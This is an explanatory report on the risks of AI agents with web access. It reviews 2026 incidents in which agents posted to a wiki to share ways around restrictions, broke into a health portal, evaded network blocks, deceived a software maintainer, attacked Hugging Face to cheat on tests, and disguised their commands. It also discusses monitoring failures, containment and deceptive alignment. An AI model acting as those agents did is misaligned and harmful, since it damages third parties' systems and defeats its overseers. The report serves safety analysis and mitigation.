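To fetch a page, an agent's software sends the computer hosting it a message with the page's address, a return address and usually a description of the software. Most sites keep a record of these messages. If a law firm's agent opens a small company's staff page ten times in the week before a takeover bid, the company's web administrator can see that somebody at the law firm is interested, even though the agent has only read a public page.

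A web address can carry text, and many sites receive search queries this way. An agent that puts a client's name in a query has disclosed the name to the site, even if the search fails. An attacker can exploit this with a prompt injection that tells the agent to include private data in the next address it opens.

Opening a web page can also change something. Web software uses one kind of request to fetch a page and another to submit data, and by convention a fetch should change nothing important. Many sites break this convention. For example, an email may contain a link that cancels a subscription as soon as someone opens the link. An agent that opens every link in a mailbox to summarize the emails could cancel several subscriptions, even if its operator allowed it only to fetch pages.

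### The incidents of 2026

The first four incidents in this table began with a request for information, and the last two began as cyber tests.

| Incident | Task | Intended access | What the agents did beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki, from May | Find information on the web within a time limit | Live web, reading only | Posted thousands of messages |
| Medicare portal, June | Research medical spending | Live web, no account on the portal | Opened non-public files and created a test file |
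| US agencies, summer | Gather information from federal websites | Live web | Reposted public data and found access keys |
| Search exercise, September | Find information about a blogger | Saved copy of the web | Sent questions to an outside chatbot |
| Hugging Face, July | Exploit flaws in test software | Isolated machines with a software repository | Reached the internet and broke into a company |
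| AISI, July | Break into a practice network | Live internet and code | Targeted real people and organisations |

### Incidents that began as a search

OpenAI meant the agents in the wiki incident to read the internet but not write to it, according to researchers cited in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. The agents discovered they could write to DSEWiki, an obscure wiki for programmers. They used it to exchange answers and ways around restrictions, and continued after its administrator began deleting their pages. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found about 17,000 posts on the wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

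Volunteers have since found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consist of only a few posts. Many lack independent confirmation, and most of the newly found sites have not been linked to a particular company.

The Medicare incident was more serious. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine as part of a capability test, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. It reports that the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. The agent then broke into the portal that publishes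 statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

In its email to the government, OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or taken passwords, and the Australian government also said it had no sign of a wider breach. OpenAI said publicly that its models had "attempted to look up answers" and taken actions it did not intend, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

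The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the American incidents involved only public information. Agents gathering data from the Securities and Exchange Commission posted some of it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. Others found developer keys for access to Department of Education data. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

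The September incident happened although OpenAI had tried to keep the agent off the live web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* gives OpenAI's account. During training, the agent had to find information about the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned unrelated results, the agent wrote code to contact other search engines, but the network blocked the requests. The agent then found a supporting network service that could still reach the internet, and used it to question a public chatbot. After getting an answer to a test question, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked for more ways to reach the web.

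These four incidents are direct evidence that an agent can go from looking for an answer to acting on other people's systems, even when it has read no hostile text and its task doesn't involve hacking. They don't show how often this happens. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of training and test runs, so such behaviour may be very rare. But even one breach in every hundred million runs would mean ten in a billion, and the review may also have missed some breaches.

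All four incidents involved agents in training or testing, and at least one agent lacked the safeguards of a public product. An ordinary search assistant would probably be less likely to behave this way, but we can't tell from these incidents how much less.

### Incidents that began as a cyber test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents live internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, and its agents did not break out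 of their test environment.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined. These rates are rough because the runs affected one another. One agent left accounts and instructions on the software-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

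AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the task. The error can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

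The break-in at Hugging Face involved many more agents. OpenAI had asked them to exploit known flaws in test software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. It meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the models ran without the cyber safeguards the company uses in deployment, and the model that mainly drove the incident was a research prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet and then other organisations' systems.

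OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received a task that was accidentally impossible and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway.

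The agents could post to the message board because their retrieval access also let them write. OpenAI had given them access to an internal repository so that they could install software packages, and the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough to leave messages there.

ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that the difficult test had led agents to cheat by "looking up solutions online". Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly intended to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers. Both accounts can be true if the agents cheated in several ways. In either case the agents were seeking information, but their original task already required them to break into software, unlike a task such as comparing campsites.

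The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their own commands, so even a complete log was not fully reliable evidence.

### What happens when the permitted route fails

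In several of these incidents, the agent went beyond its task after an allowed method had failed. The Medicare agent couldn't get the data it was looking for, the search tool in the September incident returned unrelated results, and many of the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had impossible tasks. A person might report that the information wasn't available, but training that rewards a model only for the right answer does little to encourage this.

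OpenAI's explanation for the cheating before the Hugging Face attack fits this: cheating had succeeded in earlier training runs, which reinforced it. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) reports that agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cyber security, including one with a protein database and one with a spreadsheet. The habit is therefore not limited to models given a hacking task.

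Penalising the behaviour may not be enough. OpenAI said that its training already correctly penalised what the agent did in September, and it decided not to resume training that model. It also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that agents should be allowed to give up. That might help with research tasks too, if models earned some reward for honestly reporting that they had found nothing.

### Telling the people affected

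The owner of a website can't repair a change or close a security gap without knowing about it. The Australian agency's own systems had not detected the Medicare breach. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, but didn't notify the agency until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, so the gap the agent had used stayed open for almost three months.

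OpenAI also kept quiet about the wiki for weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. The company has since introduced a framework for investigating and disclosing such incidents.

Australia plans to require AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning AI actions that go against what the developers intended. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a government review of the Medicare breach, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A new regulator could test models and impose large penalties. The government will also consider changes to criminal law for serious misconduct, and it plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

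OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. A reporting law wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into a portal, but it could shorten the time others have to exploit the same gap.

### Saved copies of the web

An agent that searches a saved copy of web pages sends nothing to the original sites, so it can't change them. Nobody can plant a new page in the copy after it is made, although it may already contain harmful ones.

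A saved copy goes out of date, and how much this matters depends on the question. Suppose an operator renews the copy every *T* days and a fact changes at random, on average *r* times a day. If users look the fact up at random times, the chance that it has changed since the last renewal is

$$P = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{rT}$$

If a stored copy is renewed every 30 days, a fact that changes about once a year will be out of date in 4 percent of lookups, and a price that changes about once a week in 77 percent. Such a copy would therefore be good enough for most questions about chemistry or history but nearly useless for comparing air fares.

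A saved copy of the web also has limited coverage, because many sites create a page only when somebody fills in a form. A statistics portal with five menus of 20 options each can produce 3.2 million tables, and a program that copies the web will save few of them. An agent researching medical spending would need this kind of page. The operator could download the underlying data in advance, but only for topics it expects users to ask about.

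The copy also has to be properly isolated. OpenAI had assumed in September that its agent couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the connection.

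The stored copy of the web can also contain things the agent shouldn't see. The September agent guessed that its question came from a public test of search agents, downloaded the test from that copy and searched it for the answer.

### Lists of allowed sites

An agent limited to a list of allowed sites can still read current pages, but it can touch fewer of other people's systems. If the Medicare agent had been able to reach only a few approved sources of health statistics, it couldn't have moved freely from one government site to another, though it might still have attacked a site on the list.

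A list of allowed sites doesn't limit what the agent may do on them. Almost any list for programmers would include GitHub, where AISI's agents carried out most of their worst actions. The list should therefore also include which operations are allowed on each site, such as downloading a file but not proposing a change to it. AISI is now building more precise network controls for its hacking tests and will require staff to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default.

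Limiting an agent to a list of approved sites reduces coverage, mostly for unusual questions. With a list of major newspapers and government sites, the agent can answer a question about an election, but the list won't include the website of a small campsite. The operator could let the agent request new sites, but someone would have to review them.

### No credentials

An agent without passwords or access keys can't send email from a user's account, make a purchase or change a private document. This restriction probably hinders a research assistant least, because most public pages don't need a login. It does block access to subscription journals and a company's internal files, but an operator can issue credentials for those that allow only reading and expire when the task ends.

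Withholding credentials doesn't prevent a break-in, however. The Medicare agent had no account or password but got in through a flaw in the public part of the portal. An agent may also find credentials while it works, as OpenAI's agents did at the Department of Education.

### Human approval

An operator can require a person to approve an agent's actions before they take effect. This works best for a few clear decisions with visible consequences, such as sending an email or paying for a booking. AISI credits human judgement with stopping some of its agents' most serious attempts, including the malicious code that the maintainer refused, but says the margin was narrow in several cases.

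Asking a person to approve every page would be impractical. A deep-research system may cite more than a hundred pages for one question, and someone who has approved that many harmless requests may stop reading them. Many dangerous requests would also be hard to recognise, since an attack on a public form can look like an ordinary query to anyone who isn't a security expert.

The operator can reduce the burden by asking for approval only when a request would change something. But its software then has to distinguish reading from writing on every site the agent visits, which OpenAI's restrictions failed to do on the German wiki.

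## How much more can a model do with tools than without them?

Tools raised the scores of three 2026 models on one hard exam by 5.5 to 17.3 percentage points. These gains don't show how much the models would help someone who wants to cause harm, because that person can use a search engine too. In a large laboratory trial, novices with language models and the internet did about as well as novices with the internet alone. The trial was still too small to rule out a substantial benefit, and it used models from mid-2025.

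### The same model, twice

The cleanest way to measure what tools add is to give one model the same questions with and without them. Developers often do this with *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. The table shows three such pairs of scores, and the last column gives the fall in the number of wrong answers with tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Fall in wrong answers |
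|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

The first pair of scores comes from an online summary of Anthropic's results, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The second comes from a Hacker News comment that lists the scores Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. The third is DeepSeek's own result, as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. On 2,500 questions, chance typically shifts a score by about one point, which is too little to explain these gains.

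Comparisons between the rows are less reliable, because each company chose its own tools and DeepSeek doesn't describe its set in detail. Some questions also include images, and a developer whose model reads only text has to leave those out, so its percentage is based on a different set of questions. DeepSeek's model was 16.3 points behind Mythos 5 without tools and only 4.5 points behind with them. That might mean tools let a weaker model catch up, but it might also reflect differences in the tools each company used.

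Search creates another problem, because people discuss the exam's questions online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview, it blocked websites known to discuss them. A second Claude model then read the transcripts and flagged any answer that seemed to come from such a site, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong. Without these checks, some of the gain could have come from finding the answers online. OpenAI's agent tried to find answers this way in September, when it downloaded the test it was taking.

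Published rankings often mix scores with and without tools. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, AI Stats lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 54.7 percent with tools. There's AI For That lists the same model at 46.9 percent, seven points below Kimi K2.6's 54.0 percent, without stating whether either model had tools. The lower Opus score is probably without tools. If Kimi had them, most or all of its lead comes from that difference.

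Some developers publish a model's score with tools or without them, but not both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score with tools, 57.2 percent, but no score without them, so readers can't work out from it how much the tools contributed.

### Missing facts, computation and context

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview web search, a page fetcher and code execution together. The software also condensed the model's context every 50,000 tokens, so the model could work through up to 3 million tokens on a question. The gain of 7.9 points therefore combines several effects. A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, such as the date of an obscure treaty. Code can multiply two 12-digit numbers, whose product is unlikely to be on any web page. And a model that can keep track of a long task may solve it without new information.

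Better context management can improve a model's performance a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward notes it had chosen to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The second run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. Neither setup gave the model facts about the games, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

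Retrieval can also serve this purpose by recovering text the model has already seen. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can write notes that carry over between context windows and search earlier windows for details the notes left out.

How much a tool helps also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that access to files for storing notes improved Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's. But on the exam, the model that scored lowest without tools gained the most from them. One possible reason is that search helps most when a model lacks facts, while notes help most when a model is good at using them, though these results cover too few models to establish this.

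To separate the effects, a researcher could run a model four times: without tools, with search only, with code only and with both. Suppose it scores 50, 56, 54 and 58 percent. Search alone adds 6 points and code alone adds 4, but together they add only 8. The difference is the interaction:

$$I = s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{search}} - s_{\text{code}} + s_{\text{none}} = 58 - 56 - 54 + 50 = -2$$

A negative value means that either tool alone is enough for some questions. A positive value means that some questions need both, for example a search to find data and code to analyse them. All four runs should have the same token limit, because otherwise a gain may come partly from the extra tokens.

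### Compute-equivalent gain

Seven points on an exam and seven points on a coding test may represent very different improvements. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more computing power developers would have needed in training to get the same improvement without the tool. The calculation has four steps:

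1. Test a model trained with computing power *C*, without the tool. Call its score *p*.
2. Test a model trained with the same computing power, this time with the tool. Call its score *p**.
3. Estimate the computing power *C′* that a model without the tool would need to reach *p**.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Suppose that every tenfold increase in training compute raises the score on some test by *s* points, and that a tool raises it by *g* points. Then

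$$g = s \log_{10}\frac{C'}{C} \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C} = 10^{g/s}$$

If *s* is 10 and the tool adds 7 points, the gain is 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or about 5. The tool then raises the score on this test as much as five times the training compute would. If *s* is 20, the same 7 points are a gain of only about 2.2. Converting the exam scores above into compute gains therefore requires an estimate of how fast scores on that exam rise with training compute.

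Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. They looked for cases where a small model with a tool beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower limit for the gain. For example, Toolformer, with 6.7 billion weights, outscored GPT-3, with 175 billion, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. They estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much computing power to train as Toolformer, so Toolformer's gain on those tests was more than 20. On question answering, Toolformer also beat OPT, another large model, which took about seven times as much computing power to train as Toolformer.

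| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computing cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, a model trained to use a browser | More than 13 on one question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieving text similar to the text being predicted | More than 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Less than 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |

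A gain of 20 means a model matches one trained with 20 times the computing power on the tasks tested, not overall. Extra training improves a model at most tasks, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Similarly, the small lookup-trained model that wrote biographies almost as accurately as one with 7 billion weights may not be as good at other tasks. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate and don't know how the gains change as models grow. Their figures also describe models much weaker than current ones, and a model that already does arithmetic well has less to gain from a calculator.

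The low cost of these methods matters for safety because many more people can afford to add a tool to a finished model than can train a new one. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, and 0.1 percent of that is $50,000. They suggest that developers keep a "safety buffer", which means applying protective measures before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability, in case somebody adds a tool that raises it to that level.

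### Why not just use a search engine?

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. It can be zero even when tools greatly improve the model. Suppose a filtered model can answer none of the questions on a subject from memory, but answers 60 percent with a search engine. If a person with the same search engine would also answer 60 percent, the model adds nothing except perhaps some saved time.

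This is why O'Brien and colleagues expect little uplift from connecting a filtered model to a search tool. The argument is most convincing when a single page states the answer, as in their open-book test.

The argument is less convincing when the answer is spread over many pages, or when the hard part comes after the reading. For example, someone whose home-brewed beer keeps turning sour can search and find hundreds of pages and a dozen possible causes. A model can select the causes that fit the recipe, combine advice from several pages, look at a photograph and suggest what to check next. The brewer could do all this alone, but it would take longer, and a beginner might give up. But a beginner is also less able to notice when the model is wrong.

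### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, including YouTube, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The comparison is therefore close to the one O'Brien and colleagues had in mind.

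The participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each, from June to August 2025. Their five tasks together served as a model of dual-use work in virology. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the people assessing the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks.

Very few did. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates is

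$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is thus compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter, and also with models raising it more than two and a half times.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people finished, the trial had little power to detect a difference. If models had doubled the odds of success, it would have had only about a 36 percent chance of finding a significant effect.

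Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, and those who succeeded with models did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

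The participants' behaviour helps explain why the benefit wasn't larger. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got the details wrong in a task that involved analysing DNA sequences. In that task, people with models ordered their first materials sooner but chose the right ones about as often as the other group. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

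The trial supports the view that a search engine already gives a novice much of what a model from mid-2025 could offer. A small filtered model with a search tool would probably have helped the participants no more than these commercial models. But the trial didn't compare models that could search with models that couldn't, and it left out parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case.

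### Browsing in OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They included web browsing in the biology training because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on tests of biological risk.

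The researchers rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. They also trained it to answer biology questions using a browser, so that it learned to alternate between reasoning and searching. In one test, where the model had to find errors in laboratory instructions, they blocked websites that might contain the answers.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to browsing and to the model no longer refusing questions. Ending refusals can raise scores without adding knowledge. For example, the released model scored zero on one test because it refused every question. Even after the training, the model was worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, though it did about as well as o3 on tests by the outside organisation SecureBio. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory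 instructions.

Browsing made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The model didn't try to use its browser in 74 percent of cases, and it found something helpful in only 4 percent. It more often failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned a promising approach too soon, and a search engine can't do much about these weaknesses. The researchers had blocked pages with published solutions, so the 4 percent doesn't include cases where the model could have copied an answer.

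Most of the other open-weight models in the study had neither a browser nor the extra training, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with them. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored as well or nearly as well as the released gpt-oss without browsing. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, because an attacker would gain little from it that other models didn't already provide.

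All these tests scored the models' answers. None measured whether a person would accomplish more with the model than with a search engine, and the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that good answers may not lead to success in a laboratory. The two studies also concern different people, and a skilled attacker who retrains a model may get more out of it than a student with four hours of instruction in using one.

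### What developers say about newer models

Models have improved considerably since the trial. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Only vetted users have direct access to Mythos 5.1. The public version, Fable 5.1, has the same weights but adds safeguards that block hazardous biology requests.

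Anthropic based this judgement on automated tests and evaluations involving people. The judgement is a reason not to treat the trial's result as reassurance about current models, but it doesn't provide a measured success rate to compare with the 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, and it has reasons both to be cautious and to play down the danger.

A new trial could test the search-engine argument more directly with three groups. One would have only the internet, another would also have a filtered model that can search, and the third would have an unfiltered model that can search. If the first two groups did equally well, O'Brien and colleagues would be right that search adds little to the danger of a filtered model. Any further advantage in the third group would show how much the knowledge in the weights still matters when everyone can search. The trial would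 need far more than 153 people, or easier tasks that more participants could finish.

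## Do tools replace knowledge in the weights or add to it?

So far, tools seem mostly to add to knowledge in the weights. In 2026 the best models got better at using tools, and the top scores on tests of memorised facts also rose. This weakens an influential argument that agents are a relatively safe way to make AI more capable, because the argument compares systems of equal capability. Tools make a system safer overall only if they replace enough of the capability that developers would otherwise have trained into the weights.

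### Christiano's case for agents

In 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that people should publish more about what language model agents can and can't do. He wrote at the request of the evaluation group that later became METR, but spoke only for himself. Some people concerned about AI risk feared that such publications would speed up AI development, and he replied in part that faster progress in agents might not be bad for safety.

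One reason was that people can follow what such an agent does. AutoGPT, an early example, took a goal from the user and repeatedly had a language model write the next step in ordinary words. Christiano described such agents as models that solve tasks people can understand and pass on the results in an understandable form. Because each step only has to look sensible to a human, the developer doesn't need to train the system towards a measurable target, which it could learn to meet by cheating (reward hacking).

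He was comparing better agents with a larger model trained end to end, meaning that training adjusts the whole system to produce good results, regardless of the steps in between. He was especially concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it has worked out that this will let it pursue other aims later. He thought this risk grows with the complexity of the model trained end to end. Better agents would let developers reach any given level of capability with smaller models, and he wrote that this shift makes the world safer if capability stays fixed.

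Christiano's other reason was that if companies spend billions on larger models and very little on agents, they leave easy improvements unused. Someone could later make those improvements quickly and cheaply, and AI would become much more capable before anyone had prepared for it. Christiano called this an overhang. Early work on agents would use up some of the easy improvements and leave less to be gained suddenly.

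He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by about half a day later. A later day is worth more, because researchers can then study powerful systems directly and governments tend to react to capabilities they can see. If a later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the exchange is worthwhile when

$$0.5\,v > 1$$

For technical research he guessed that *v* was about 2, perhaps much more, which puts the exchange at or above break-even. But he was also open to replacing the 0.5 with any value from 0 to 0.9, so the result is ambiguous, as he said.

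Christiano tentatively guessed that better agents would do more good than harm, but he said he would hesitate to speed them up on purpose and strongly discouraged others from trying to make AI safer that way. Companies were already looking for these improvements, so a safety researcher who joined in would change very little.

### Goals in the prompt or in the weights

Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related argument the same year about where an agent gets its ability to pursue goals. The ability may come from scaffolding, the ordinary software that sends prompts to a model and decides what to do with the answers. The agent's goals are then written in the prompts, where a person can read and change them. If the ability instead comes from training that rewards success at a task, the goals are somewhere in the weights and are hard to check.

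He therefore wanted developers to use training for qualities such as honesty, and to leave the pursuit of goals to the scaffolding. He recognised that a model that had picked up aims of its own in training might write misleading plans into the prompts, falsely reassuring the people who read them. More computing power might also favour agents whose parts communicate in ways no human can follow. He thought developers could prevent this by insisting on readable communication, even if performance suffered somewhat.

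### The objections

Oliver Habryka replied that existing agents barely fitted Christiano's description. He said that AutoGPT didn't really work, and that he knew of no fair test in which splitting a task across several model calls beat one good prompt. He expected developers to train agents end to end on complicated tasks, which would move the planning into the weights and produce one of the hardest kinds of AI to audit.

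Christiano answered that writing out reasoning and using tools would give models a growing advantage over answering immediately, and that end-to-end training would add little. He predicted that even agents trained end to end would reason in steps that at least look understandable and would use tools built for people.

Another commenter doubted that work on better agents would draw developers away from some easier and more dangerous method, because agents built on language models already seemed by far the easiest way to powerful AI and developers would build them anyway. This is the more damaging objection, because the commenter can accept everything Christiano said about equally capable systems and still deny that his comparison describes the choice developers face.

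Events since then have supported both men on different points. Models gain a lot from written reasoning and tools, and they still mostly write in words. Wijk and colleagues could largely follow the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in by reading their transcripts. But OpenAI trains agents with rewards for results, and says this reinforced their cheating. Christiano had thought agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared, which now looks too optimistic.

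### From agents to stored facts

Christiano was writing about plans and tasks, and his argument applies less well to facts. The part about legibility carries over best. If a model has to look up every fact, its log shows which facts it had available when it made a plan. The log is harder to fake than written reasoning, because a model can write a misleading explanation but can't use a fact it doesn't have. This advantage shrinks if people can't read the lookups, as with Co-LMLM's queries.

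Christiano's worry about deceptive alignment applies poorly to memorised facts, because it was about planning. A model that has memorised every capital city is no more likely to deceive its developers than one that looks them up. Moving the capitals into a database makes the model smaller but leaves its planning in the weights.

Facts about how developers train and monitor models may be an exception. A model can't deliberately behave differently when unmonitored without some information about who monitors it and how. In a later discussion of Christiano's argument, one commenter suggested filtering such facts out of the training text and unlearning any that remained, so that a model would have to reason about them in writing, where a monitor could see it. An agent with web access could look the facts up, but the search would appear in its log.

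### The displacement share

Both sides of this dispute fit into a simple calculation. Suppose tools add *G* units of capability to a system. Without tools, developers would have obtained some of that gain anyway by training more into the weights. Call this part the displacement share, *d*. Each unit of capability gained through tools carries a risk *r*<sub>t</sub>, and each unit gained through the weights carries a risk *r*<sub>w</sub>. The added risk is then *r*<sub>t</sub>*G* with tools and *r*<sub>w</sub>*dG* without them, so tools lower the risk only if

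$$r_t\,G < r_w\,d\,G \qquad \text{or} \qquad d > \frac{r_t}{r_w}$$

Christiano compares at fixed capability, so he in effect assumes that *d* is 1, in which case tools help whenever they are safer per unit than weights. The commenter who doubted that agents displaced anything in effect thought that *d* was close to 0, in which case tools add risk no matter how safe each unit is.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose *G* is 12, *r*<sub>t</sub> is 2 and *r*<sub>w</sub> is 3, so that each unit of capability from tools carries a third less risk than a unit from weights.

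| Displacement share | Added risk with tools | Added risk without tools | Effect of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 36 | Safer |
| 5/6 | 24 | 30 | Safer |
| 2/3 | 24 | 24 | None |
| 1/3 | 24 | 12 | Riskier |
| 0 | 24 | 0 | Riskier |

In this case, tools make things worse unless at least two thirds of what they add would otherwise have come through the weights, even though tools have a clear advantage per unit.

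Nobody has measured *r*<sub>t</sub> or *r*<sub>w</sub>, and it isn't obvious that anyone could. Risk from tools includes prompt injection and break-ins, while risk from weights includes hazardous knowledge that nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded the model. These risks don't share a natural scale. The formula also treats each unit as equally dangerous, although web access is more dangerous when the model plans well. It ignores the benefits of greater capability as well as timing, and without timing it can't represent the argument about overhang.

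Progress on agents can also improve the models themselves. Christiano himself expected developers to train models on the results of their agents' work, because agents that had to reason everything out each time would probably be uncompetitive. Tools would then help put more knowledge into the weights. Better agents also attract investment, and some of that money pays for larger models. Either effect could make *d* negative, in which case the condition could never hold.

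### What test scores can reveal about *d*

The displacement share depends on what developers would have done without tools, which nobody can observe. Let *K*<sub>1</sub> be the capability that developers added through the weights over some period, and *K*<sub>0</sub> what they would have added in the same period if tools hadn't existed. Then

$$d = \frac{K_0 - K_1}{G}$$

Suppose tools added 12 units in a year and the weights added 20. Then *d* is 0 if the weights would also have added 20 without tools, and two thirds if they would have added 28. The test scores would be the same in both cases.

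Closed-book scores are still informative. If they had stalled or fallen as tools spread, that would suggest developers had begun to rely on lookup. If they kept rising at the old rate, *d* could be large only if scores would otherwise have risen much faster, and that faster rise would need an explanation.

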